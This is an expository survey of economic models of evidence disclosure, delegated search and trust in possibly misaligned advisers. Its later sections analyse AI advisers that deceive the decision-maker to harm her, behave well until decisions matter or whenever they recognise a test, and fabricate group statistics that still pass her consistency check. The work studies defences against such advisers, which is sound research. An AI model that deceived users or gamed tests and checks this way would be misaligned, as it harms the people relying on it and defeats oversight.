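A stricter standard of proof helps against a committed sender because it makes the sender design a better signal. In this model, the evidence is whatever the sender happens to have, so a stricter standard cannot improve it.

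Suppose the receiver announces that she will guess "yes" after silence with probability r. A sender with bad proof will stay silent, and her accuracy works out as

0.4 + 0.6q + r(0.2 − 0.6q).

She should therefore set r to 1 if q is below 1/3 and to 0 if it is above, as she already does in equilibrium. She also gains nothing by rewarding the sender for admitting that the claim is false. To get the admission, she would have to guess "yes" at least as often after it as after silence, and every "yes" after an admission is wrong.

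Hart and colleagues give the example of a dean who wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Professors with good news show it and get 90. Those with bad news hide it, so the dean cannot tell them from professors without evidence and pays both groups their joint average of 50. If the dean's loss is the square of the error, the average loss is 150, compared with 450 if nobody showed any evidence.

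The dean cannot do better by announcing a salary policy in advance. To separate professors with bad news from those with none, the dean would have to pay the first group more than the second, although the first group is worth less. Bringing the two salaries closer together always reduces the loss, and the best common salary is 50.

Hart and colleagues prove that this holds whenever three conditions are met. The sender must be able to show all its evidence or to pass for any type with less. It must also want the highest reward whatever it knows. Finally, the receiver's payoff must rise to a single peak and then fall as the reward increases, whatever she believes. There is then only one truth-leaning outcome, and it matches the outcome of the receiver's best commitment. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome, outside exceptional cases, by ruling out equilibria in which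 a group of sender types could gain by jointly changing what they disclose.

Hart and colleagues apply the theorem to the right to remain silent. In the United States, judges and juries may not hold a defendant's silence against him. Since the best rule coincides with ordinary inference, they conclude that courts should be free to draw an adverse inference from silence. In the one-fact example at q = 0.5, a receiver who promised to ignore silence would always guess "yes", and her accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%. The argument concerns only the accuracy of decisions, but the right to silence also protects people from coercion.

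Commitment becomes useful again when senders want different things. Hart and colleagues change the example so that half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, while the other half have bad news and are worth 30. Those with bad news now want a salary close to 50, because a higher one brings unwelcome duties. Without commitment, the dean pays everyone 45, for a loss of 225. If the dean can promise 35 for bad news and 65 for silence, the loss falls to 25, because the professors with bad news are willing to reveal it when both salaries are 15 away from 50. Without the promise, the dean would cut the 65 to 60 once a professor stayed silent, and the professors with bad news would anticipate the cut and hide their news.

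### When the sender can show only part of what it has

A receiver may have time for only one or two pieces of evidence. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) considers a sender who has scores on two tasks, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to accept the sender's request only if the scores add up to at least 1, but the sender can show only one of them. If she accepts any score above one half, she makes a mistake in 1/4 of cases. Requiring a score of at least two thirds reduces this to 1/6, and no other rule does better.

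Bayes' rule gives the standard of two thirds if the speaker always shows the better score. After seeing a score of s, the listener knows that the other lies between 0 and s, and the request is justified if that other score is at least 1 − s. This has probability (2s − 1)/s, which reaches one half at s = 2/3. She therefore does not need to commit to this standard in advance. She also makes fewer errors than if she saw one score chosen at random, which would give an error rate of 1/4, because she can infer something about the hidden score from the speaker's choice.

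The most useful rule sometimes looks arbitrary. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, five independent facts are each true with probability one half, and the listener wants to accept only if at least three are true. The speaker can prove two. If the listener accepts whenever the speaker proves any two facts, she wrongly accepts in all ten states where exactly two are true, an error rate of 10/32. She can instead split the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accept only if the speaker proves two facts from the same group. Whenever at least three facts are true, two of them must share a group, so she never rejects a justified request. She wrongly accepts in only four states, an error rate of 4/32.

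Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the listener never needs to randomise in these accept-or-reject problems, and that some equilibrium supports her best rule. Other equilibria may be worse for her, as in the ten cases above, so a promise can still help her by determining which equilibrium the parties play.

A listener who can check facts herself has a guarantee that holds for any prior. In Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, a speaker who wants a request accepted makes a claim about two facts, which may be a lie, and the listener can check one of them. Let δ be the probability that the request is justified. If she rejects everything, her error rate is δ. If she checks one fact at random and accepts whenever it matches the claim, she accepts every justified request. A speaker with an unjustified request has to lie about at least one fact, so the check exposes a lie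 at least half the time, and her error rate is at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of δ and (1 − δ)/2 is never more than 1/3, so by choosing the rule with the lower bound she is right at least two thirds of the time.

### When the sender hides options

A sender can also control which choices the receiver hears about. For example, companies planning a merger consider several ways to structure the deal and show the regulator only the one they like best. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) analyzes how much a receiver loses by leaving such a search to someone with other interests. Before the search, the receiver announces which proposals she will accept. The sender then finds n options and proposes one. The receiver sees what the proposal is worth to her, but not the other options, and can accept it or keep the status quo, which is worth 0 to both parties.

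A more elaborate procedure would not help her. Instead of using a procedure in which the sender reports on its findings and she then picks an option, she could list every option the procedure might end with and announce that she will accept exactly those. The sender would then propose the same option it would have led her to pick under the original procedure.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that the receiver can always secure at least half of the expected value of the best option by setting a single threshold. Their proof uses work on *prophet inequalities*, which compare a gambler who sees random prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each on the spot with a prophet who sees them all and takes the best. Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a suitable threshold gets at least half of what the prophet gets on average. The same result applies to the receiver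 because the sender proposes his favourite among the options that clear her threshold, and a gambler who saw the options in the sender's order of preference would take the same one.

Let x_1 to x_n be the values of the options to the receiver. They are independent and none is negative. Choose a threshold θ that the best option reaches with probability one half. Write (x_i − θ)⁺ for the amount by which option i exceeds θ, or 0 if it falls short. The best option is worth at most θ plus all these excesses added together, so

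E[best] ≤ θ + Σ E[(x_i − θ)⁺].

Now consider what the receiver gets. With probability one half, at least one option clears the threshold, and the sender proposes an option worth at least θ. This contributes θ/2. She also gets any excess over θ. If option i is the only one to clear the threshold, the sender has to propose it, and she gets its whole excess. All the other options fall short with probability at least one half, whatever option i is worth, because that is the probability that every option falls short. Each option therefore adds at least half of its expected excess, and

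E[receiver] ≥ ½(θ + Σ E[(x_i − θ)⁺]) ≥ ½ E[best].

If a value can occur with positive probability, there may be no θ that gives exactly one half. She must then accept either values of at least θ or only values above θ, and one of the two rules works.

The decision-maker needs to know how her own values are distributed and how many options the sender examined, but not what the sender wants. The proof still assumes that the sender prefers some acceptable option to none, because a hostile sender could propose nothing and leave her with the status quo.

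Suppose there are two options, each independently and equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the decision-maker, and the sender proposes the worst one she will accept. If she accepts anything, she gets the worse of the two, which is worth 1/3 on average, less than the 1/2 she would average by picking at random. If she sets a threshold of 0.5, both options meet it a quarter of the time, and she gets the worse one, worth 2/3 on average. Exactly one meets it half the time, and it is worth 3/4 on average. In the remaining quarter, neither does and she gets nothing. Her overall average is 1/6 + 3/8, or about 0.54, compared with 0.67 if she always got the better option.

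| What the sender proposes | No threshold | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The worst acceptable option | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| An acceptable option at random | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| The best option | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The best threshold against the first sender is about 0.41, which gives the decision-maker 0.55. The proof uses a higher threshold, 0.71, which gives her only 0.42, still above the guaranteed 0.33. With an aligned sender, any threshold hurts her, because it makes her refuse the best option when its value is below the threshold.

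As with a stricter standard of proof, the threshold works only if the sender believes that the decision-maker will keep to it. Otherwise she is back at 0.33. With evidence, her ordinary inference from silence made a promise unnecessary, but here she has no substitute for one.

The guarantee of one half cannot be improved in general. Suppose nearly every option is worth 1 to the decision-maker, but the sender has a 1% chance of finding one worth 100, and the sender prefers the ordinary options. The best option is worth about 2 on average. If she accepts ordinary options, the sender proposes one almost every time and she gets about 1. If she holds out for the rare option, she gets 100 with probability 1%, which also averages 1. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that accepting only some of the ordinary options barely helps when there are many of them.

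Better guarantees are possible if the sender's tastes are unrelated to the decision-maker's. A threshold secures her at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best option's expected value, provided the values vary continuously. If she can also see how much the sender gains from its proposal, she can demand more for herself when the sender gains more. This raises the guarantee towards 74.5% as the number of options grows. With n options, the proven guarantee is 74.5% × (1 − 6/n), which exceeds the simple threshold's 63% only when there are at least 40 options.

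Kleinberg and Kleinberg also allow for the cost of searching. Both parties know the possible options and what each would be worth, but the sender incurs a cost to find out whether an option is feasible. The receiver should score each option by dividing the cost of checking it by the chance that it is feasible, then subtracting the result from the option's value to her. If she accepts only options that score above a suitable threshold, she secures at least half of what she could get from the best search, after costs. If the sender can check only a limited number of options, the guarantee drops to about 32%. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, extend such guarantees to a broad class of search problems. In a simple version, they find that randomized rules do better than deterministic ones in particular cases but not in the worst case.

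### If the sender can invent options

In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, if the receiver accepts an option that the sender did not find, she keeps the status quo and the sender incurs a penalty. The sender therefore has no reason to make options up.

The guarantee disappears if the sender can pass off a fake as real. Suppose the sender can present a worthless option as one worth 0.9 and gains if the receiver accepts it, and she learns its true value only afterwards. The fake passes any threshold below 0.9 because her threshold now applies to the sender's claims, which it can inflate without penalty. In the two-option example, she gets 0 instead of 0.54.

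If the sender can design genuine options to order and the decision-maker's threshold is 0.5, it designs an option worth exactly 0.5 to her and keeps every other advantage for itself. She gets 0.5 every time, slightly less than the earlier average of 0.54. The proof fails at the step where a single acceptable option brings her its whole excess over the threshold, because the sender no longer offers any. But if she accepts nothing below 0.8, a sender that can design an option worth 0.8 to her will do so, provided it still gains from the deal.

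### Menus for people who make mistakes

The receivers so far have always recognised the best option in front of them. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study a person who sometimes misjudges her own preferences. An algorithm ranks the available items and shows her the top few, and she picks one. The algorithm does not adjust its ranking to anticipate her choice, and is misaligned only in that its ranking differs from hers.

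In the paper's opening example, Alice chooses between three routes, and only the first has any value to her. She mistakes the second for the first 10% of the time but never confuses the first with the third. Choosing alone, she is right 90% of the time. An algorithm that shares her ranking and shows its top two would offer the first and second routes, so she would still be right 90% of the time. A misaligned algorithm that offers the first and third makes her right every time, because it removes the route she sometimes mistakes for the best one.

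Another of their examples has four items worth 100, 2, 1 and 1 to her. They model her errors with a *Mallows distribution*, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. At the accuracy they assume, she puts two neighbouring items in the right order 73% of the time. The table gives her expected payoff from different menus in this model.

| Items on the menu | Her expected payoff |
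|---|---|
| All four | 65.0 |
| First and second (aligned) | 73.6 |
| First and third | 84.6 |
| First and fourth | 91.8 |
| Second and third | 1.7 |

The aligned algorithm is better for her than no algorithm, and one that disagrees with her about the minor items is better still. But one that leaves out the first item is disastrous. The R_0 floor does not protect her here, because the menu removes options she had before.

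Song and colleagues explain the pattern by swapping two items in the algorithm's ranking to put the worse one ahead. This makes her less likely to pick the better of the two and more likely to pick each of the other items. The swap therefore helps her if both items are among those she values least, and hurts her if the better one is her favourite. When only her favourite has any value, the best algorithm ranks it first and reverses her order for the rest. For items in between, the effect depends on how accurate she is. Under the Mallows distribution, a swap tends to hurt her if she is very error-prone, but it can help if she is fairly accurate, the two items are far apart in her ranking, and some other item is worth much more than either.

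They also show that if the algorithm is as accurate as she is and agrees with her on every item that has any value to her, a menu with at least two items but not all of them always leaves her better off than choosing alone.

A single algorithm often serves many people with different tastes. Song and colleagues show that an algorithm that makes no random errors can always achieve the highest average payoff, but it may leave some people worse off than they would be on their own. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, it will serve the 99%. A little randomness can then make everyone better off than they would be on their own. When an unusual item occasionally appears on the menu, the few people who want it gain a lot, while most of the others see that it is not for them and ignore it.

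## An adviser who is truthful with known probability and hostile otherwise

In most of the models so far, the receiver knows what the sender wants. But someone who consults an unfamiliar expert or an AI system may not even know whether the adviser is misaligned. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a receiver who knows only the probability that her adviser is misaligned. With probability α, the *alignment probability*, the adviser truthfully reports what it believes about the state. Otherwise it can send any message, and the receiver prepares for the one that would hurt her most.

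For each rule she might follow, she works out

α × (her expected payoff if the adviser is truthful) + (1 − α) × (her expected payoff if it does as much harm as it can)

and picks the rule with the highest total. That total is her guarantee, because no behaviour by a misaligned adviser can push her expected payoff below it. She can always ignore the adviser, so the guarantee is never less than R_0.

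### Guessing one of N possibilities

Suppose there are N equally likely states, the adviser knows which one holds, and the receiver earns 1 for guessing it correctly. If she always follows the adviser, she is right with probability α, the probability that the adviser is truthful, because a hostile adviser will always name a wrong state. If she ignores the adviser, she is right with probability 1/N. She can therefore guarantee herself max(α, 1/N) by choosing the better of the two.

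No other rule guarantees more. If the hostile adviser picks at random among the N − 1 wrong states, the state it names is true with probability α, and each of the others is true with probability (1 − α)/(N − 1). When α is at least 1/N, the named state is at least as likely as any other, so even a receiver who knew how the adviser lied could not be right with probability greater than α. When α is below 1/N, the hostile adviser can tell the truth just often enough that the named state is no likelier than the rest, and its messages then carry no information.

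| Alignment probability | Guarantee with 2 states | Share recovered | Guarantee with 10 states | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 0 | 30% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 20% | 60% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 80% | 90% | 89% |

An adviser that is truthful with probability 30% and hostile otherwise is useless when there are two equally likely states. If it always lied when hostile, the decision-maker could guess the opposite of its report and be right 70% of the time. It therefore tells the truth two times in seven when hostile, so that its reports are right half the time overall. With ten equally likely states, it always lies when hostile and spreads its lies evenly over the nine wrong answers. The state it names then has a 30% chance of being the true one, and each of the others has about an 8% chance. By following the report, the decision-maker is right three times as often as she would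 be alone, even though the adviser is probably hostile.

### The trust region

Most advisers don't know the whole truth, so Dworczak and Smolin let the adviser report a belief, meaning a probability for each state. The receiver may also have private information. They prove that every optimal rule is equivalent to one in which the receiver chooses a set of beliefs, the *trust region*. If the report falls inside it, she takes the report at face value, combines it with her own information by Bayes' rule, and acts. If the report falls outside, she acts as if the adviser had reported the closest belief in the region.

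"Closest" refers to what a mistake would lose her. Suppose the correct belief is m but she acts on m′. Her shortfall is

D(m, m′) = (her best expected payoff at m) − (her expected payoff at m from the response that is best at m′).

Mathematicians call this quantity a *Bregman distance*. If she states a probability and loses the square of her error, it equals (m − m′)². If she instead guesses "yes" or "no" about a single fact, the distance between probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 is zero, because she guesses "no" at both.

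This form is optimal because a hostile adviser can send any message. The receiver has a set of responses, each specifying how she will act given her own information. If a response is not best under any belief, she can replace it with one that does better in every state, so she should keep only responses that are best for some belief. Since a hostile adviser can trigger any response in the set, whichever message she has attached it to, the harm the adviser can do depends only on which responses the set contains. She can therefore assign messages to responses with only the truthful adviser in mind. The trust-region rule does this by answering a report of m with the response that is best at m if she has kept it, and otherwise with the one that has the smallest shortfall at m.

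A hostile adviser triggers the response with the largest shortfall given what it really believes, which takes the decision-maker to the far edge of the region. A bigger region helps her when the adviser is truthful but lets a hostile adviser cause a larger shortfall, so its size is a compromise between the two cases.

The region can always be a single connected piece. If it had two separate parts, she could fill the gap with responses that do at least as well in every state as some mixture of a response from each part. The hostile adviser couldn't use these added responses to hurt her more, because a mixture is never worse for her than the worse of the two responses in it, and the adviser could already trigger either one. With three or more states, though, a straight line between two trusted beliefs may pass outside the region.

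### Why she needs no promise

In earlier sections, a stricter standard of proof or a threshold for accepting proposals helped the receiver only if the sender believed that she would keep to it. Here she doesn't need to be believed. Her interests and the hostile adviser's are exactly opposed, so they are playing a zero-sum game, and in such games a *minimax theorem* often shows that it doesn't matter who moves first. Dworczak and Smolin prove one for the case where the adviser's beliefs and the receiver's private information take finitely many values. The receiver can then guarantee as much by announcing a rule as she would get by responding to the hostile adviser's best strategy if she knew it. In the guessing task, for example, following the reports guarantees her α, and the hostile adviser can hold her to α by lying at random.

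Her scepticism is also ordinary Bayesian reasoning. In the equilibrium that Dworczak and Smolin describe, only truthful advisers send reports inside the region, so she is right to take those reports at face value. Both kinds of adviser send reports outside it, in proportions that make her correct posterior equal to the belief at the edge. A truthful adviser can therefore convey moderate beliefs exactly, whereas a specialist with a constant bias can convey only intervals.

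The result can also be used to check that a proposed rule is optimal. The rule is optimal if the hostile adviser has a strategy that does the most harm against it and the rule is a best response to that strategy.

### How much alignment is enough

If the probability α that the adviser is truthful is low enough, a hostile adviser can ensure that no report moves the receiver from her prior. Dworczak and Smolin call the highest such α the *minimal viable alignment*. Above it, she gains from the adviser in any problem where every piece of information is of some use to her. They prove that this threshold always lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of states.

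If truthful reports follow different patterns in two states, a hostile adviser can hide the difference only when α, the probability that the adviser is truthful, is at most one half. The hostile adviser's messages must differ between the states in the opposite direction, by enough to cancel the difference in truthful reports. But it knows about the state only what a truthful adviser would know, so its messages cannot differ between the states by more than truthful reports do. It must therefore speak at least as often as the truthful adviser to cancel the difference.

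The lower figure applies to an adviser that knows the state. If its messages carry no information, each message has the same probability in every state. The message "state 1" appears with probability at least α when state 1 holds, so it does so in every other state too. The same is true of the other N − 1 messages. The N probabilities add up to at most 1, so α is at most 1/N.

Having more states lowers the threshold only if the adviser can tell them apart. Suppose there are ten states but the adviser knows only whether the true one is among the first five. If the receiver guesses at random within the half the adviser names, she is right one time in five when the adviser is truthful and never when it is hostile. Her chance of being right is then α/5, which is better than the 1/10 she would get alone only if α is above one half. In general, if the adviser has K possible beliefs and none of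 them is a linear combination of the others, the threshold is 1/K.

The threshold can also stay at one half when the adviser has many possible beliefs. Suppose each belief has an equally likely opposite, and the two average to the prior. At α = 1/2, a hostile adviser can report the opposite of its belief, so that the beliefs behind each report average to the prior. Dworczak and Smolin analyze a symmetric case of this kind, in which the trust region is a ball and the threshold is one half for any number of states. The encouraging result for ten states therefore depends on the adviser's beliefs pointing in many different directions without cancelling in such pairs.

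### Two states and an interval of trusted reports

With two states, the bounds of 1/N and 1/2 coincide, so the receiver needs an adviser that is truthful more than half the time. A report is a single probability, and the trust region is an interval around the prior. Dworczak and Smolin show that if every piece of information is useful to her and the adviser's belief can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the interval grows steadily from containing only the prior at α = 1/2 to covering everything from 0 to 1 at α = 1.

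In their example, a doctor must decide whether a patient needs further tests. Her interview gives her one probability that the patient is ill, and an AI system's reading of an X-ray gives another. Each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the two are independent given the patient's true condition. She wants to test only patients who are ill, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If she trusted both probabilities, she would test whenever they added up to at least 1. On her own she makes the right decision 75% of the time, and with a truthful AI system she would make it 83.3% of the time.

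Because the problem is symmetric, the trusted interval runs from some l to 1 − l. Reports below l have two sources. A truthful system sends one when its belief is below l, which has probability αl, and its belief is then l/2 on average. A hostile system sends one when its belief is above one half, which has probability (1 − α)/2, and its belief is then 3/4 on average. Together these must average to l, so

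αl × l/2 = (1 − α)/2 × (3/4 − l).

The solution is

l = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α).

| Alignment probability | Reports she trusts | Guarantee with the trust region | Guarantee if she trusts every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | only 0.5 | 75.0% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 76.7% | 68.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 79.7% | 77.5% |
| 1 | all | 83.3% | 83.3% |

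If the doctor takes every report at face value, a hostile system can claim to be certain and completely override her own judgement. She is then right only a quarter of the time. Unlimited trust guarantees her less than having no AI system unless α is above 6/7 (about 86%). The trust region prevents this loss, but the guaranteed gain is small until α is high. At α = 0.75, it is only a fifth of what a truthful system would add.

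At that level of alignment, a report of 0.99 counts as 0.64. A doctor whose own estimate is 0.30 will not order the test, however high a probability the system reports, because the two figures add up to less than 1. Dworczak and Smolin see a parallel in American regulators' clearance of DrAid, a chest X-ray system, as an aid to triage but not for making clinical decisions by itself.

The interval can be asymmetric. If finding a sick patient matters more than sparing a healthy one, the interval shifts upwards, so she accepts higher reports than before and becomes more sceptical of low ones. In general, it shifts towards beliefs at which new information changes her decision least, because a false report does less damage there.

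### Two actions and an all-or-nothing rule

The doctor benefits from moderate reports because her own information lets her adjust how strongly she responds to them. A decision-maker with only two actions and no information of her own is less able to compromise.

Suppose a lender can make a loan that earns her 0.6 if the borrower repays and loses her 0.4 otherwise. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the adviser knows which will occur. Refusing earns her nothing. Let G be the expected gain from lending in the cases where the adviser knows that lending is better, counting all other cases as zero. Let L be the expected loss from lending in the remaining cases, counted the same way. Here G is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and L is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

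Whatever rule the lender uses, some message gives the highest probability of a loan, b, and some message gives the lowest, a. With a truthful adviser, she can do no better than lend with probability b in the good cases and a in the bad ones, which earns her bG − aL. A hostile adviser swaps the two and leaves her with aG − bL. Weighting these by α and 1 − α gives

b[αG − (1 − α)L] + a[(1 − α)G − αL].

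This is linear in a and b, so one of the extreme rules is always optimal.

- If she always refuses (a = b = 0), she gets 0.
- If she always lends (a = b = 1), she gets G − L.
- If she does whatever the adviser recommends (a = 0, b = 1), she gets αG − (1 − α)L.

Following the adviser beats refusing when α is above L/(L + G), and it beats lending when α is above G/(L + G). She should therefore trust the adviser completely if α is above

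max(L, G)/(L + G)

and ignore it if α is below. For this loan the threshold is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

| Adviser | Her expected payoff | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (she always lends) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Truthful with probability 0.7, otherwise hostile | at least 0.15 | 25% |
| Always truthful | 0.30 | 100% |

At α = 0.7, she guarantees herself 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.15. The only features of the loan that affect the rule are L and G.

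The threshold is lowest, at one half, when L and G are equal. It rises as one becomes larger relative to the other, because she has less to gain from advice and more to lose when one guess is already much the better bet. For the claim that is true with probability 0.3, guessing "yes" instead of "no" gains 1 if the claim is true and loses 1 if it is false, so G is 0.3, L is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.7. An adviser with α = 0.6 therefore can't help her guess "yes" or "no" about this claim, but it could help her if she had to state a probability and was penalised for the square of her error.

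### Where α comes from

Dworczak and Smolin take α as given, but most people would probably have no way to find it out. A decision-maker cannot infer it from an adviser's record of correct answers, because a truthful adviser can be mistaken and a hostile one can give good advice until a decision is important enough. A hostile system might also behave well whenever it recognises a test. Dworczak and Smolin cite Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in which the decision-maker keeps an AI system from knowing whether a task is real or a test.

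However, she does not need to know α exactly. Under any fixed rule, she does at least as well with a truthful adviser as with the most harmful one, so her guarantee rises with α. If she is confident that α is at least 0.7, the rule for 0.7 gives her at least the payoff guaranteed at 0.7. But if the lender overestimates α, thinking it is 0.7 when it is really 0.5, following the adviser guarantees her only 0.05, half of what she would expect with no adviser.

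The lender's risk also depends on whether α applies to each loan separately or to the adviser as a whole. If she uses one AI system for a thousand loans, it may be either aligned on all of them or hostile on all of them. At α = 0.7 her expected payoff is still at least 0.15 per loan, but she now has a 70% chance of gaining 0.3 per loan across the whole thousand and a 30% chance of losing as much as 0.2 per loan. In practice she would notice the losses and stop, and a patient hostile adviser would anticipate this and behave well for a while. The model leaves out such strategies because it covers only a single decision.

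### What she must know about the adviser's information

The receiver also has to know how well informed the adviser is. Suppose the claim again has probability 0.3, and she believes the adviser knows the truth when its evidence is actually wrong one time in five. At α = 0.75 she follows the adviser and expects to be right at least 75% of the time. But a truthful adviser is right only 80% of the time, and a hostile one, which reports the opposite of what its evidence suggests, is right 20% of the time. Her real guarantee is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%, below the 70% she would get alone. The threshold for following this adviser is about 0.83 instead of 0.7.

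The trust region depends on the adviser's information in the same way. The doctor's calculation relied on the system's belief being equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a truthful system often had good reason to be nearly certain, near-certain reports would be more credible and she should trust a wider range of reports.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) also consider an AI system that may be aligned or adversarial, but they ask which decisions to delegate to it and which information to let it see.

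### Whether total hostility is too pessimistic

Few advisers want the receiver to do badly for its own sake. Dworczak and Smolin defend the assumption of hostility as a form of caution, arguing that the receiver may be unable to rule out any particular output from a misaligned system. An adviser with its own goal will usually do less damage, and the loan example shows how much less. Suppose the lender follows the adviser's recommendations at α = 0.7.

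| What the adviser does when misaligned | Her expected payoff | α above which following it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends whatever hurts her most | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Always recommends refusing | 0.21 | 1/3 |
| Always recommends lending | 0.24 | 0 |

A misaligned adviser that earns a commission on every loan would always recommend lending. The lender would have lent without advice, so following this recommendation leaves her no worse off. A truthful adviser would warn her off bad loans, so she benefits on average from having the adviser even if the chance that it is truthful is tiny.

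A cautious lender therefore gives up the most when α is moderate. At α = 0.5, a lender who guards against hostility ignores the adviser and gets 0.10. Following the adviser would give her 0.20 if it only wanted its commission, but 0.05 if it were hostile. Whether she should plan for the worst case depends on how sure she is about what a misaligned adviser wants.

### Handing over every decision

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reaches what sounds like the opposite conclusion. It finds that an agent must be almost perfectly aligned with a person for her to expect, in every possible problem, to do at least as well by delegating to it as by choosing for herself.

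If the decision-maker and the agent share the same values, she must *totally trust* the agent's beliefs, by a theorem of Dorst and colleagues (2021). This means that for any quantity and any number t, if she learns that the agent expects the quantity to be at least t, she must then expect the same. Herrmann and colleagues extend this to agents whose values may differ from hers. If she would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it too.

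The condition is so strict because "any decision" includes problems built around a single disagreement. Suppose the decision-maker would prefer option A if she learned what the agent believes and wants, while the agent prefers option B. She could then face a choice between two options that match A and B in the states where the agent has those beliefs and aims, and are identical in all other states. If she delegates this choice, she gets the option she likes less in every state where the choice matters, with no gain in the other states to offset the loss.

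In a narrower range of problems, she can tolerate disagreement. In one of their examples, a person who thinks the probability of rain is 0.5 will be offered a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The agent's probability is either 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks the agent is far too cautious, because she believes that rain is certain in the first case and impossible in the second. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent takes the bet only when its probability is 0.6, which she believes is exactly when it will rain. At lower prices it always accepts and at higher prices it always refuses, as she would without knowing its probability. She should therefore let it decide whatever the price, even though at x = 0.9 it would refuse the bet and she would want to accept if she learned that its probability was 0.6.

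Different values can be tolerable too. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice may open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. The average is −$12.50, so she leaves it shut. Bob gets to rule out one amount that is not in the box, but he weighs each sum by its square root, so that a loss of $400 counts only four times as much as a gain of $25. If he leaves the box shut when indifferent, letting him decide earns Alice about $23 on average, compared with $29 if he had the same information and shared her values. (Herrmann and colleagues also have Alice pay him a fee of $50 and conclude that she should still delegate, but a fee that large would wipe out the gain.)

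They add that an agent may have options that the decision-maker lacks. If the agent's worst option is better for her than her own best one, she should delegate even to an agent that wants to harm her.

The adviser in *Robust Trust* fails the test for universal delegation, because the receiver would disagree with every choice it made if she learned that it was hostile. Suppose the lender had agreed in advance to accept its decision on every loan, and the next loan would earn 0.6 or lose 1.8 with equal probability. G is still 0.3 but L is now 0.9, so at α = 0.7 she would be guaranteed only 0.21 − 0.27 = −0.06, whereas refusing the loan would give her 0. For any α below 1, full trust is a mistake on loans whose possible loss is large enough relative to their possible gain.

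Dworczak and Smolin's receiver has made no such agreement. She knows which problem she faces, chooses her trust region for that problem, and keeps the final decision. She ignores the adviser on the second loan and refuses it.

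## A receiver who does not know how the information was produced

A receiver who knows how the sender chooses its signals never expects less than R_0. A receiver without that knowledge can still secure R_0 by preparing for the worst, as with the trust region. Many people without that knowledge instead act on any report that seems plausible, and they can end up worse off than if they had decided alone.

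### A false report that matches the known averages

Fudenberg and Liang study a designer who decides which patients to treat and can ask an AI system for help. She knows that a risky treatment would succeed for 40% of patients and fail for 60%. She earns 1 for each treatment that succeeds, loses 1 for each that fails, and gets 0 for each patient she leaves untreated. Without help she treats nobody, because treating everyone would bring 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient, so R_0 is 0.

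She then gives the system an extra attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. She doesn't know how the attribute relates to the need for treatment, so she asks the system and treats every group in which it reports that at least half the patients need treatment. She can check only that the reported rates average to the 40% overall rate she already knows.

Suppose the patients in the smaller group are exactly the ones who need treatment. An aligned system reports this, and she gets an average of 0.4 per patient. A misaligned system can instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This report implies the correct overall rate, 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, so it passes her check. She treats the whole larger group, none of whom need treatment, and gets an average of −0.6 per patient. Alone she would make the right decision for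 60% of patients, compared with all of them with the aligned system and none with the misaligned one.

The proof that the receiver gets at least R_0 assumed that she knew how each signal depended on the state. Here she relies on the sender to tell her, and the sender can lie as long as the averages are correct. She can still guarantee herself R_0 by giving the sender no extra attribute, so her choice is how much to let it influence.

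### Trust, distrust and hedging

The designer doesn't know the system's motives, so she cannot tailor the attribute to them. Each attribute therefore gives her a best case and a worst case. Fudenberg and Liang assume she can find an attribute that splits the patients in any proportions she likes. They then look for the *efficient frontier*, the pairs of best-case and worst-case payoffs where she cannot improve one without making the other worse.

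The *distrust point* is at one end, where the system gets no useful attribute and both payoffs equal R_0. The *trust point* is at the other end, where the attribute marks exactly as many patients as need treatment, so an aligned system might be able to sort them perfectly.

Suppose 30% of a group need treatment, and an attribute marks a fraction q of the group, where q is at most 30%. If she treats the marked patients, she gains q in the best case, where all of them need treatment, and loses q in the worst case, where none of them does. The system cannot persuade her to treat the unmarked patients, because at least half of them would have to need treatment. They make up at least 70% of the group, so the overall rate would then be at least 35%, not 30%. The frontier is therefore a straight line from the distrust point to the trust point, and each gain in the best case lowers the worst case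 by the same amount.

The frontier has this shape whenever fewer than a third or more than two thirds of a group need treatment. If 80% need it, she treats everyone by default and earns 0.6. The system can persuade her to leave at most 20% of patients untreated. She then earns 0.8 if none of those patients needed treatment and 0.4 if all of them did.

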